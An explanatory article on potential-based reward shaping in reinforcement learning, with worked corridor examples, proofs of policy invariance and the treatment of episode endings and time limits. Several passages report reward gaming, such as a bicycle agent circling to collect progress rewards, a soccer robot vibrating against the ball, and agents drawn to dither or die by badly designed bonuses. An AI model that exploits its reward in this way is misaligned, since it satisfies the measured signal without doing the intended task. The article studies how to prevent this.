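# Potential-based reward shaping and how it affects the measurement of reinforcement learning agents

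## Why agents are rewarded for progress, and how such rewards misfire

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the designer rewards the agent only at the end of a long task, learning can take a very long time, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping often speeds up learning, but it has also produced agents that keep collecting the small rewards and never finish the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a rule, known as potential-based shaping, for designing the extra rewards so that they cannot change which behaviour is best.

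### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to the next state. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The state was how far the bicycle leaned, how that lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. Each action combined a twist of the handlebars with a shift of the rider's weight. The reward was negative when the bicycle fell over and zero otherwise.

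A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting state until the task ends or a time limit is reached. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, either undiscounted or discounted. Training logs usually show the undiscounted return, which is the plain sum. Most agents train to maximise the discounted return, in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where t starts at 0 and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for about half.

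The value function V^π(s) is the discounted return an agent can expect from state s if it follows policy π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and only then follows π. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues, gives the link between the two:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

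Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states that the action might lead to. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would have nothing left to learn, because it could take the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

### The corridor

A corridor task is small enough to work out by hand. The agent starts 10 steps from a goal, and each action moves it one cell towards the goal or one cell back. A wall behind the start keeps the agent in place if it tries to step back from there. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.99 and the time limit is 300 steps. Each cell also has a potential Φ, equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by 10, so Φ is −1 at the start, −0.1 one step from the goal and 0 at the goal. The potential is not part of the task, but a designer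 can use it to build progress rewards.

An agent that walks straight to the goal receives its reward of 1 on the tenth step, so its discounted return is 0.99^9, or 0.914. An agent that arrives on the hundredth step gets 0.370. The undiscounted return is 1 in both cases, so it does not reflect the delay. At the start, the Q-value of stepping forward and then walking straight on is 0.914, while the Q-value of bumping into the wall first is 0.904. The right move is therefore worth only about 1% more than the wrong one, and this difference exists only for an agent that already knows where the goal is. Until it first reaches the goal, an agent that starts with every estimate at zero has no reason to prefer either action.

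### Why a reward at the goal alone is slow

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) points out that researchers often blame sparsity for the difficulty of a problem, but it finds only a handful who define the term. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the usual sparse reward for tasks with a goal as having two values, one within some tolerance of the target and the other everywhere else. It notes that agents may get very little signal early on, when successes are rare.

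How rarely an agent reaches the goal by chance depends heavily on distance. The corridor is an easy task. An agent that picks its moves by coin flip needs 110 steps on average to reach the goal, and it gets there inside the time limit in about 96% of episodes. If the corridor were 100 steps long, the average would rise to 10,100 steps, and with the limit still at 300, fewer than one episode in ten million would end at the goal. All the others would return exactly zero whatever the agent did, which gives it no basis for preferring one action to another.

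In one of Randløv's bicycle training runs, the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. Learning to balance was still feasible, because a beginner falls constantly and is punished for every fall. The agents needed about 500 falls on average. But if the task were to reach a point a kilometre away, with a reward only on arrival, an agent that could ride only 7 metres would never receive the reward.

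Reaching the goal once does not solve the problem either, because the reward comes after a long series of actions and the agent has to work out which of them led to it. Randløv's example is a rider who turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and falls without knowing which turn was the mistake. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), similarly notes that when an agent is learning to balance a pole on a cart and only a crash carries a penalty, all other states look alike until the value of crashing has spread back to them. In the corridor, the simplest learning methods update one cell's estimate from the next cell's, so the first straight walk to the goal improves the estimate only for the last cell before it. Each further walk extends the improvement back by one cell.

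Recent evidence suggests that finding the way is the main obstacle. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. Agents trained on the goal reward alone soon learned not to die. At the end of training, under 2% of episodes ended in lava, while 22% ran out of time. In 88% of the episodes that ran out of time, the agent had never crossed the line.

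One large advantage of sparse rewards, as Randløv made clear, is that the trainer needs to know only which outcomes are good, not how to do the task. She cites Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played more than a million games against itself and came to handle one opening position differently from the experts. Analysis showed that the program's strategy was better. A designer who rewards particular intermediate steps risks limiting the agent's freedom to find such strategies, because the steps may be the wrong ones.

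### Task reward and shaping reward

The word "shaping" comes from psychology. Parr illustrates it with a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. A trainer who waited for the complete performance might never give a reward. The owner keeps changing what earns a reward, which Parr doubts is practical with robots. In reinforcement learning, designers usually define the extra reward once instead and use it throughout training.

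The agent then trains on the sum of two rewards, R + F. The task reward, R, defines what the agent is meant to achieve, and the designer adds the shaping reward, F. Parr wants the best policy for R + F to also be the best policy for R alone, and to be easier to find. Designers repeatedly failed to meet the first requirement.

### The one-way progress bonus

The obvious shaping reward is a one-way progress bonus, which rewards the agent for moving closer to the goal but does nothing when it moves away. In Klassen's example, every step has a reward of −1, each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. A step forward therefore nets +2 and a step back −1, so an agent that steps forward and then back gains 1 point and ends up where it started.

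Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a goal worth 100 points. It gains 3 points for each step toward the goal and loses 1 point for every step it takes in any direction. Walking straight to the goal earns 120 points. Stepping back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, so after 121 round trips the agent has more than it would have earned by walking straight to the goal. With no discount and no time limit, its total grows forever. Deducting another 3 points for each step away from the goal would close the loophole, since each round trip would then lose 2 points.

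Discounting changes these totals but doesn't remove the problem. At γ = 0.99, the same endless dithering is worth only about 51, compared with 110 for walking to the goal, so the agent should walk to the goal. At γ = 0.996, dithering is again worth more. Whether this bonus ruins the task therefore depends on the relative sizes of the bonus, the step cost, the goal reward and the discount, and a designer who picks them by intuition may not notice when they favor dithering.

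In the corridor, a bonus for progress can make stepping back and forth worth more than reaching the goal. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for every step that reduces the distance to the goal and nothing for a step that increases it. Walking straight to the goal then has a discounted return of 1.87, made up of 0.96 in bonuses and 0.91 for the goal. Stepping forward and back until the time limit has a discounted return of 4.78, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent can collect no more bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes and delayed endings.

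Nor does the trouble depend on stepping back and forth between two cells. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that it arises on any loop along which the measured distance changes. By the time the agent is back where it started, its gains and losses of distance have cancelled. The one-way bonus pays for all the gains and charges for none of the losses, so every lap yields a profit equal to half the total change. (None of the 20 agents they trained with such a bonus learned its task.)

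### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The best-known real case is again a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) moved on from balancing to the harder problem of balancing while riding to a goal. In their first experiments, described in a passage that Klassen quotes, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They wrote that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", since the agent earned reward on the roughly half of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Circles of a certain size are also a very stable way to ride a bicycle, which helped.

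Later accounts change the story. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely copied list of agents that followed their instructions literally but not as intended, describes the bicycle as circling the goal, and Parr describes the reward as a bonus for balancing. The original version is more instructive because its reward looks so sensible. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to a target 1,000 metres away, using one neural network for balancing and another for steering, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). The same paper reports that about twenty years later, better learning algorithms completed the ride with a single agent and no shaping.

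In the soccer case, which the list credits to Ng and colleagues, a robot was supposed to score goals, and its designers added a reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as it could. This bonus rewards an event rather than a distance, but the robot collects it through the same kind of loop, by touching the ball, letting go and touching it again. Parr notes that the accumulated reward for touching can outweigh the reward for scoring, and that balancing the two by hand is hard.

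Rewards can also misfire without making an agent repeat a loop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a reward for staying near the centre of the lane, combined with rewards for safety, can lead a car to persistently follow other vehicles at low speed. The car earns a reasonably high reward for driving in a way that nobody wanted.

Designers still use progress rewards. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a weight of 1,000 for scoring and 0.05 for velocity towards the ball, so one goal is worth 20,000 steps of running at the ball at unit speed. Small weights make a misfire less likely but, as the calculations above suggest, don't rule it out. The robots in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learned to search for the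 ball with no separate reward for finding it, but the robot in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still earns a reward for moving towards its goal, among many other terms.

Ng and colleagues traced several of the well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that did not come from differences in a potential, which suggests that the form of a progress reward matters as well as its size. Progress rewards can also mislead the designer. With the one-way bonus in the corridor, a training log of summed rewards would show 2 for the agent that walks straight to the goal and 15 for the agent that never arrives.

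## The potential-difference rule and why it leaves the best policy unchanged

Without discounting, a designer can stop a progress bonus from rewarding loops by making the penalty for a step away from the goal equal to the bonus for a step towards it. But most agents discount future rewards, so the penalty, which comes later, counts slightly less than the bonus it should cancel. The rule that Ng and colleagues proposed accounts for discounting.

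The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each step the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it enters. The shaping reward for each step is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. In the corridor, the first step towards the goal raises the potential from −1 to −0.9, so the agent receives 0.99 × (−0.9) − (−1) = 0.109. If it steps back again, it receives −0.09. If it bumps into the wall behind the start and stays where it is, it receives 0.01. This reward for staying still doesn't change the best policy, although it looks like a mistake in the design.

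### What the theorem covers

Klassen states the theorem that if F has this form, a policy is best for R + F if and only if it is best for R. This property is called policy invariance.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a potential that depends only on the state. It requires little else if the discount factor is below 1. Without discounting, an agent's return could grow forever, so the task must also have a state that the agent can never leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach that state. The corridor without its time limit would violate this condition at γ = 1, because an agent that steps back and forth never reaches the goal. In tasks that end, the potential must also be zero wherever the episode stops, as it is at the corridor's goal.

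The best policy stays the same even if the potential is a bad one. A designer can assign the numbers at random, or even give the highest potential to the states furthest from the goal. A bad potential can slow learning, as Parr points out, but the damage is limited because the agent is still looking for the right policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves it, but gives the agent no guidance.

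### Cancelling terms along an episode

The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards of one episode. Suppose the agent passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and s_3. After discounting, the three shaping rewards contribute

γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)

γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)

γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)

Each potential that the agent receives on entering a state reappears with a minus sign when it leaves. Everything in the middle cancels, and the sum is γ³Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0). For an episode of T steps, the same cancelling gives

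Σ γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives the equation for episodes of finite length. The agent cannot influence Φ(s_0), because the starting state is set before it acts. The term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on where and when the episode stops, but it is zero if the final potential is zero. If the episode never stops, the term shrinks towards zero as γ^T does. In both cases, the shaping rewards add −Φ(s_0) to the discounted return, whatever the agent does.

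The cancellation works for endless episodes only if the potential is bounded, which it always is when there are finitely many states. With infinitely many states, a designer could let the potential grow by a factor of 1/γ with every step away from the start, and then γ^T Φ(s_T) would never shrink for an agent that kept moving away. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) uses a similar case to show that a potential alone doesn't guarantee policy invariance.

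Their paper also explains that the name "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the two end points, not on the path between them, and physicists call a force with this property conservative. Jenner and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for rewards: two finite paths with the same start, end and number of steps collect the same discounted shaping. The number of steps has to match because of the discount.

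### The corridor, with shaping added

Every walk that reaches the goal starts at a potential of −1 and ends at a potential of 0, so its shaping rewards have a discounted sum of exactly 1. Shaping therefore raises the straight walk's discounted return from 0.914 to 1.914.

Now suppose the agent takes one step forward, one step back, and then walks straight to the goal. It arrives on the twelfth step, so its task return is 0.99^11, or 0.895, and its shaped return is 1.895. The detour lowers the return by 0.018 with or without shaping.

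The detour earns a small net shaping reward. The step forward gives 0.109. The step back gives -0.09, which is discounted to -0.0891 because it comes one step later, so the agent is 0.0199 ahead when it returns to the start. With the one-way bonus, this kind of gain kept the agent in the corridor. Here, the detour also delays the shaping rewards of the full walk by two steps, which reduces their value from 1 to 0.9801. This loss of 0.0199 cancels the gain.

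In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against the common description of the theorem as saying that a loop earns no shaping reward. That is true without discounting. With discounting, a loop can earn or lose a little, but the theorem still rules out an agent raising its total discounted shaping reward by going round. The 0.01 for bumping into the wall is harmless for the same reason, since it exactly offsets the one-step delay in later shaping rewards.

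### Subtracting the potential from the Bellman equation

The other standard proof looks at one step instead of a whole episode. It uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of whatever the agent can do next. Write Q*(s, a) for the Q-value under the best policy. Then

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The return from here is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the best next action. For γ below 1, only one set of Q-values satisfies this equation in every state at once, so any numbers that satisfy it must be the right ones.

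Klassen's proof starts by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)] − Φ(s)

Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again. Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so the part taken away can go inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. If Q′(s, a) stands for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

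Q′(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the same task with R + F as its reward, so Q′ gives the correct Q-values for the shaped task. These are the old Q-values minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the best action stays the same.

At the start of the corridor, the Q-value of stepping forward was 0.914 and that of bumping into the wall was 0.904. Shaping subtracts the potential there, which is −1, so the Q-values become 1.914 and 1.904. Calculating the second value directly gives the same result. Bumping into the wall earns 0.01 and leaves the agent in the same place, so its value is 0.01 + 0.99 × 1.914 = 1.904.

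### Every policy keeps its place

Neither proof depends on the agent acting well. An episode's shaping rewards cancel in the same way whether the agent heads for the goal or moves at random, and the Bellman argument still works if the action that some policy π would choose takes the place of the best action. Klassen records the result, which is stronger than the theorem itself. For every policy π and every state s,

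V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

where V′^π is the value of the policy with shaping and V^π its value without. Chance makes no difference, because every episode from the same start shifts by the same amount and so the average does too. If episodes begin in different states, each policy's expected return shifts by the average of −Φ over those states, and that average is again the same for all policies.

Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies and the differences between their discounted returns. A policy whose discounted return is 0.018 below the best remains 0.018 below it after shaping. This matters because trained agents rarely find the best policy. If shaping preserved only the best policy's rank, a designer would have no guarantee about an agent whose policy came close to the best.

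Shaping does not preserve the ratios between returns. The 12-step walk is 2% worse than the direct one by task return but less than 1% worse by shaped return, because shaping adds 1 to each walk's return.

Reversing the sign of the potential also leaves the gap between the two walks' returns unchanged. If Φ is the positive distance to the goal divided by 10, the agent loses shaping reward as it approaches the goal, and every walk that reaches the goal has a discounted shaping sum of −1. The direct walk then has a shaped return of −0.086, and the 12-step walk has −0.105.

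Jenner and colleagues show that if a shaping reward preserves the set of best policies for every task reward, it also preserves the ranking of all the other policies. Such a shaping reward must preserve the best policies even when the task reward is zero everywhere. All policies are equally good in that case, so they must also be equally good under the shaping reward alone. The shaping reward therefore adds the same constant to every policy's expected return, which leaves the entire ranking unchanged for any task reward.

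### What goes wrong without a potential

The converse half of the theorem, as given in the lecture notes *4 Inverse RL*, is that if F is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities (the rules by which actions lead from one state to another) and some task reward R for which no policy that is best under R + F is best under R. Such an F therefore misleads the agent in at least one task, but not necessarily in the designer's.

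Jenner and colleagues prove that such a task must exist roughly as follows. If any two endless paths from the same state collected the same discounted sum of F, the designer could define Φ(s) as minus that sum. The sum from s is the first step's F plus γ times the sum from s′, so F would equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and would be potential-based. So if F is not potential-based, two paths from some state must collect different sums, say 3 and 2. We can then construct an environment where the agent chooses between these paths and earns a task reward worth 0.5 only on the path that collects 2. By task reward alone, the agent should take that path. With shaping, that path is worth 2.5 and the other is worth 3, so the agent takes the other.

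The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might follow any other. This is odd for most real tasks. Someone training an agent on a grid, for example, may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent can't jump from one corner to the other. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is still the only safe kind when the designer has such knowledge, provided that whenever two different states could follow the current one, different actions might lead to them.

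Knowing the task exactly does help, as the one-way bonus shows. A bonus of 0.1 per step changed the best policy in the corridor, but a bonus of 0.02 doesn't. Stepping away and back loses the least return right next to the goal. There it earns one bonus, worth 0.0198 after a step of discount, but it delays the goal reward and the final bonus, together worth 1.02, by two steps, which reduces their value by 0.0203. The agent therefore does better to finish. Stepping away and back becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds about 0.0205 per step.

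Even the harmless bonus disturbs the ranking below the top. The table gives the discounted returns of three walks to the goal.

| Walk | Steps | Task reward only | With potential-based shaping | With a one-way bonus of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 10 | 0.914 | 1.914 | 1.105 |
| One bump into the wall, then straight | 11 | 0.904 | 1.904 | 1.094 |
| One step forward, one step back, then straight | 12 | 0.895 | 1.895 | 1.103 |

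With the one-way bonus, the 12-step walk gets a higher return than the 11-step walk, although it reaches the goal later. Its return is also within 0.002 of the direct walk's, when the real difference is 0.018. The bonus is safe only for this goal reward and discount. If the goal reward were 0.5 instead of 1, the same 0.02 bonus would keep the agent stepping back and forth beside the goal. A designer who uses a potential doesn't need to do these calculations.

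Bahrpeyma makes the same point about the converse more generally. Shaping that is not potential-based is also safe when the designer can rely on extra structure, although people sometimes take the converse to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based. For instance, one family of methods takes back the full discounted value of every bonus before the episode ends.

Grześ notes that a shaping reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if its average over the possible next states is the same number for every action in every state. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, a gust of wind is equally likely to push it left or right. A bonus of 1 for going left and a penalty of 1 for going right then average out to zero, so no policy can gain from them. Without the wind, an agent that chose its own direction would keep going left to collect the bonus. Checking that such a reward is safe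 therefore requires knowing the transition probabilities, and people usually use reinforcement learning because they don't know these well enough.

### Why the discount factor stands where it does

Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount γ and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This can go wrong even when γ is 0.99 and the change looks trivial. Grześ explains why by writing the agent's problem as a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables that must satisfy linear equations.

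The variables are λ(s, a), the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. A visit at step t counts as γ^t of a visit. Adding up λ(s, a) over the actions gives n(s), the discounted number of visits to state s. Write μ(s) for the probability that an episode starts in s and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The visits have to obey a bookkeeping rule:

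n(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ λ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

The sum is over all states s and actions a. An agent in s′ either started there or arrived from the state it was in one step earlier, and γ accounts for that step. Subject to this rule, the agent must choose the λ that maximize the total reward.

Shaping adds λ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] to the total, summed over all s, a and s′. Collecting the terms for each potential turns this into

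Σ Φ(s′) [γ Σ λ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)] − Σ Φ(s) n(s)

The expression in square brackets equals n(s′) − μ(s′) by the bookkeeping rule. The visits n then appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving −Σ μ(s)Φ(s), the negative of the average starting potential. The agent controls none of the variables in this term, so the term can't affect which policy is best.

The cancelling works only because the γ in the shaping reward matches the γ in the bookkeeping rule. If the designer leaves it out, the visits no longer cancel and the total contains an extra

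((1 − γ)/γ) Σ n(s)Φ(s)

which grows with the time the agent spends in states with a high potential. Put more simply, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the correct shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). At γ = 0.99, the agent receives an unintended payment of 1% of the potential of every state it enters.

This is harmless in the corridor. All the potentials before the goal are negative, so the unintended reward is a penalty for taking time, and it roughly doubles the gap between the 10-step and 12-step walks.

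In other tasks, omitting the γ can change which policy is best. Suppose that γ is 0.99, that a start and a goal both have potential 0, and that two routes of two steps each connect them, one through room A with potential 10 and one through room B with potential 0. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal through A and 1.05 for reaching it through B, so B is the better route, with a discounted task return of 1.04 against 0.99. Under Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent also gains 10 when it enters A and loses 10 one step later, which discounting reduces to 9.9. The net gain of 0.1 raises the return through A to 1.09, so the agent chooses the wrong route. Under γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), it gains 9.9 on entering A and loses a discounted 9.9 on leaving, so the return through A stays at 0.99 and the agent chooses B.

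## Goals, failures and time limits: how an episode ends

After the shaping rewards of an episode cancel, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, where s_T is the state in which the episode ends. This term is harmless in the corridor, because the only ending there is a goal with zero potential. But in many tasks, the agent's actions determine which of several endings it reaches and when. If the endings have different potentials, the agent can raise its return by choosing the one with the highest potential.

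### Two endings

Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two actions. The first leads to an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second leads to an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second ending is better, but with shaping the first has a return of 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.101. At γ = 0.99, the shaped returns are 990 for the first ending and 109.9 for the second.

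The theorem assumes that the process never stops, so this result doesn't contradict it. An agent that stayed in the first ending forever would receive 0.99 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −10 at every later step. The discounted sum of these penalties is −990, which cancels the 990 it gained on arrival. In practice, the program stops the episode as soon as the agent arrives, so the agent keeps the 990.

Two earlier rules for endings did not solve the problem. According to Grześ, Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward for leaving a goal to be zero, which makes no difference if the agent never acts there. His own doctoral thesis proposed a shaping reward of zero for the step into the goal, which fails if the high potential lies one step earlier. Suppose each ending comes after an extra state that has the potential the ending had before. The agent gains 1000γ on entering the state before the worthless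 ending and loses nothing on the next step. The other route gives 10γ for its extra state and 100 one step later, a total of 110γ after discounting. The agent now chooses the worthless ending at every discount factor above zero.

### Zero potential at the end

The solution is to set the terminal state's potential to zero and compute the last shaping reward as usual. In the anteroom example, the agent still gains 1000γ on entering the first anteroom, but it loses 1,000 on the next step, or 1000γ after discounting. That route is then worth 0 and the other 100γ, as in the original task.

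In the corridor, a different potential makes it easier to see how the last step cancels the earlier shaping rewards. Let Φ be 1 minus the distance to the goal divided by 10, so that it rises from 0 at the start to 0.9 one step from the goal. This formula would give the goal a potential of 1, but the rule sets it to 0. On the first nine steps of the straight walk, the agent collects shaping rewards with a discounted sum of 0.822. The last step's shaping reward is −0.9, or −0.822 after discounting. This cancels the earlier sum, so the shaped return equals the task return of 0.914.

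If the potential falls during the episode, the agent loses shaping reward on the earlier steps and gets it back on the last one.

Grześ shows that all endings could share a nonzero potential in an undiscounted task where every episode ends, because the leftover term would be the same constant for every policy. With discounting, that term depends on when the episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a common way of making this mistake is to add a constant c to every reward, which is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) everywhere, endings included. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.02 per step corresponds to a potential of −2. This bonus would be harmless in an endless task, but here it gives an agent that avoids the goal until the time limit a return of 1.902, compared with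 1.105 for the straight walk.

The rule applies to a state only when an episode ends there. If the agent passes through the same state in the middle of another episode, the state can have its ordinary potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the result as a potential that depends on time and drops to zero at the last step, whenever that comes. Bahrpeyma warns that designers who learn the potential from data have to set this final value to zero themselves, because the learning process doesn't guarantee it.

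### A reward for dying

When the other potentials are negative, the zero rule makes the shaping reward for the last step positive, even if the episode ends in failure. That reward is γ × 0 − Φ(s), or −Φ(s).

Suppose the corridor has a pit beside the cell 5 steps from the goal, and falling in ends the episode with no task reward. With the original potential, this cell has Φ = −0.5. An agent that jumps from it into the pit immediately receives a shaping reward of +0.5, while a step towards the goal gives only 0.99 × (−0.4) + 0.5 = 0.104.

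Jumping into the pit gains nothing over the whole episode, because every episode from the start has a discounted shaping sum of 1, whether it ends in the pit or at the goal. From the cell beside the pit, an agent that walks on collects the same 0.5 of shaping over five steps, plus a goal reward worth 0.961. Walking on is therefore worth 1.461, compared with 0.5 for jumping. But an agent that has never reached the goal has no estimate of the 0.961 and has learned only that the pit gave the largest reward so far.

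Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the same effect for their lava grid. When the agent is halfway to the goal and the potential is based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava gives about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. They predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training, and it did.

The effect can also appear when a program computes the potential. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a task in which an agent must fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. At γ = 0.9, the automatic method gives the agent an extra 0.09 for each step that changes nothing if it doesn't yet have the coffee, and 0.1 if it does. Breaking a decoration, which ends the episode, gives it an extra 0.9 without the coffee or 1.0 with it. These numbers imply potentials of −0.9 and −1, so the shaping reward for picking up the coffee is zero. The designers would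 have preferred to give bad endings a different potential from good ones, but that would bring back the problem in Grześ's example.

Raising all the potentials except those of the endings does help. Müller and Kudenko consider an agent trying an action for the first time, when all its estimates are zero and only the goal gives a reward. Reaching the goal should raise the action's estimate, and any other ending should lower it. The first requires the goal reward minus Φ(s) to be positive, and the second requires −Φ(s) to be negative. So Φ(s) must lie between zero and the goal reward for every state s from which the agent can end the episode.

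The corridor's original potential fails this test, but the version that rises from 0 to 0.9 passes it at the pit, where the agent now loses 0.5 by jumping in. This version also weakens the signal at the goal, where the last step gives a total of 0.1 instead of 1.1. If the designer raised the potentials by another 1, that step would give −0.9, and the agent would learn from its first visit to the goal to stay away. Müller and Kudenko warn that a badly chosen shift can push an agent either towards or away from every ending.

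No choice of potential can make dying worse than failing to reach the goal. A designer who wants dying to be worse has to put a penalty for it in the task reward.

### Time limits

A time limit stops an episode in a state where the task could have continued. Grześ treats that state like any other ending and sets its potential to zero, as do Müller and Kudenko. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at the goal and in the lava but leave it unchanged at the time limit. Either choice can be correct, depending on the learner.

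*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons for a time limit. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when an agent must collect as much as it can in a fixed period. Nothing after the limit counts, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. In other cases the limit is there only to help training, because frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. The learner should then estimate what the agent could still have earned after the cut-off and add that to the rewards it has seen. Using an estimate of future value this way is called bootstrapping.

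They compared three agents on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where every move cost 1 and episodes stopped after three steps. An agent that knew the remaining time learned to stay where it was if it couldn't reach a goal in time. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off learned to head for the goal worth 50, however far away it was. The standard agent always set off for the nearest goal, even when it had no time to get there. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained with bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

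The last step before the time limit goes from state s to state s_T and earns task reward r. The learner then moves its value estimate for s towards a target. Potential-based shaping should lower this target by Φ(s), just as it lowers the value of every state by that state's potential.

If nothing after the limit counts, the target without shaping is r. With shaping and Φ(s_T) set to zero, it is

r + γ × 0 − Φ(s) = r − Φ(s)

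which is right. Keeping the potential would add an error of γΦ(s_T).

If the learner bootstraps, its target without shaping is r + γV(s_T), where V(s_T) is the estimated task return from s_T onwards. With shaping, the learner's estimate for s_T is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T). If the potential is kept, the target becomes

r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)) = r + γV(s_T) − Φ(s)

which is also right. Here the potential at the cut-off cancels against the estimate of future value. Setting it to zero would remove one of the two terms and leave an error of −γΦ(s_T).

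The errors are large compared with the rewards in the corridor. Suppose the time limit stops the agent just as it steps from 6 cells away to 5, and a bootstrapping learner already has the right values. The table shows the targets with the original potential.

| Learner | Correct target | Potential set to zero at the limit | Potential kept at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts nothing after the limit | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.105 |
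| Bootstraps at the limit | 1.551 | 2.046 | 1.551 |

A designer therefore has to check what the learning program does at a time limit before choosing the potential there. Many current programs bootstrap there. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice to bootstrap at time limits but not at true endings, at least for methods that learn from stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast reinforcement learning routines, makes the same distinction. With such programs, the potential should be zero at goals and fatal hazards and keep its usual value at the time limit.

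A mistake here has less effect on the return of a whole episode when the time limit is long. For a learner that counts nothing after the limit, keeping the potential changes the corridor's returns by at most γ^T, which is 0.049 for a limit of 300 steps and 0.818 for a limit of 20.

### Keeping the potential on purpose

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues deliberately break the zero rule in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023). Their agents first solve a simplified version of the task, such as one whose map shows only rooms and the doors between them. Each room's value in this simplified task then becomes the potential of every cell in that room.

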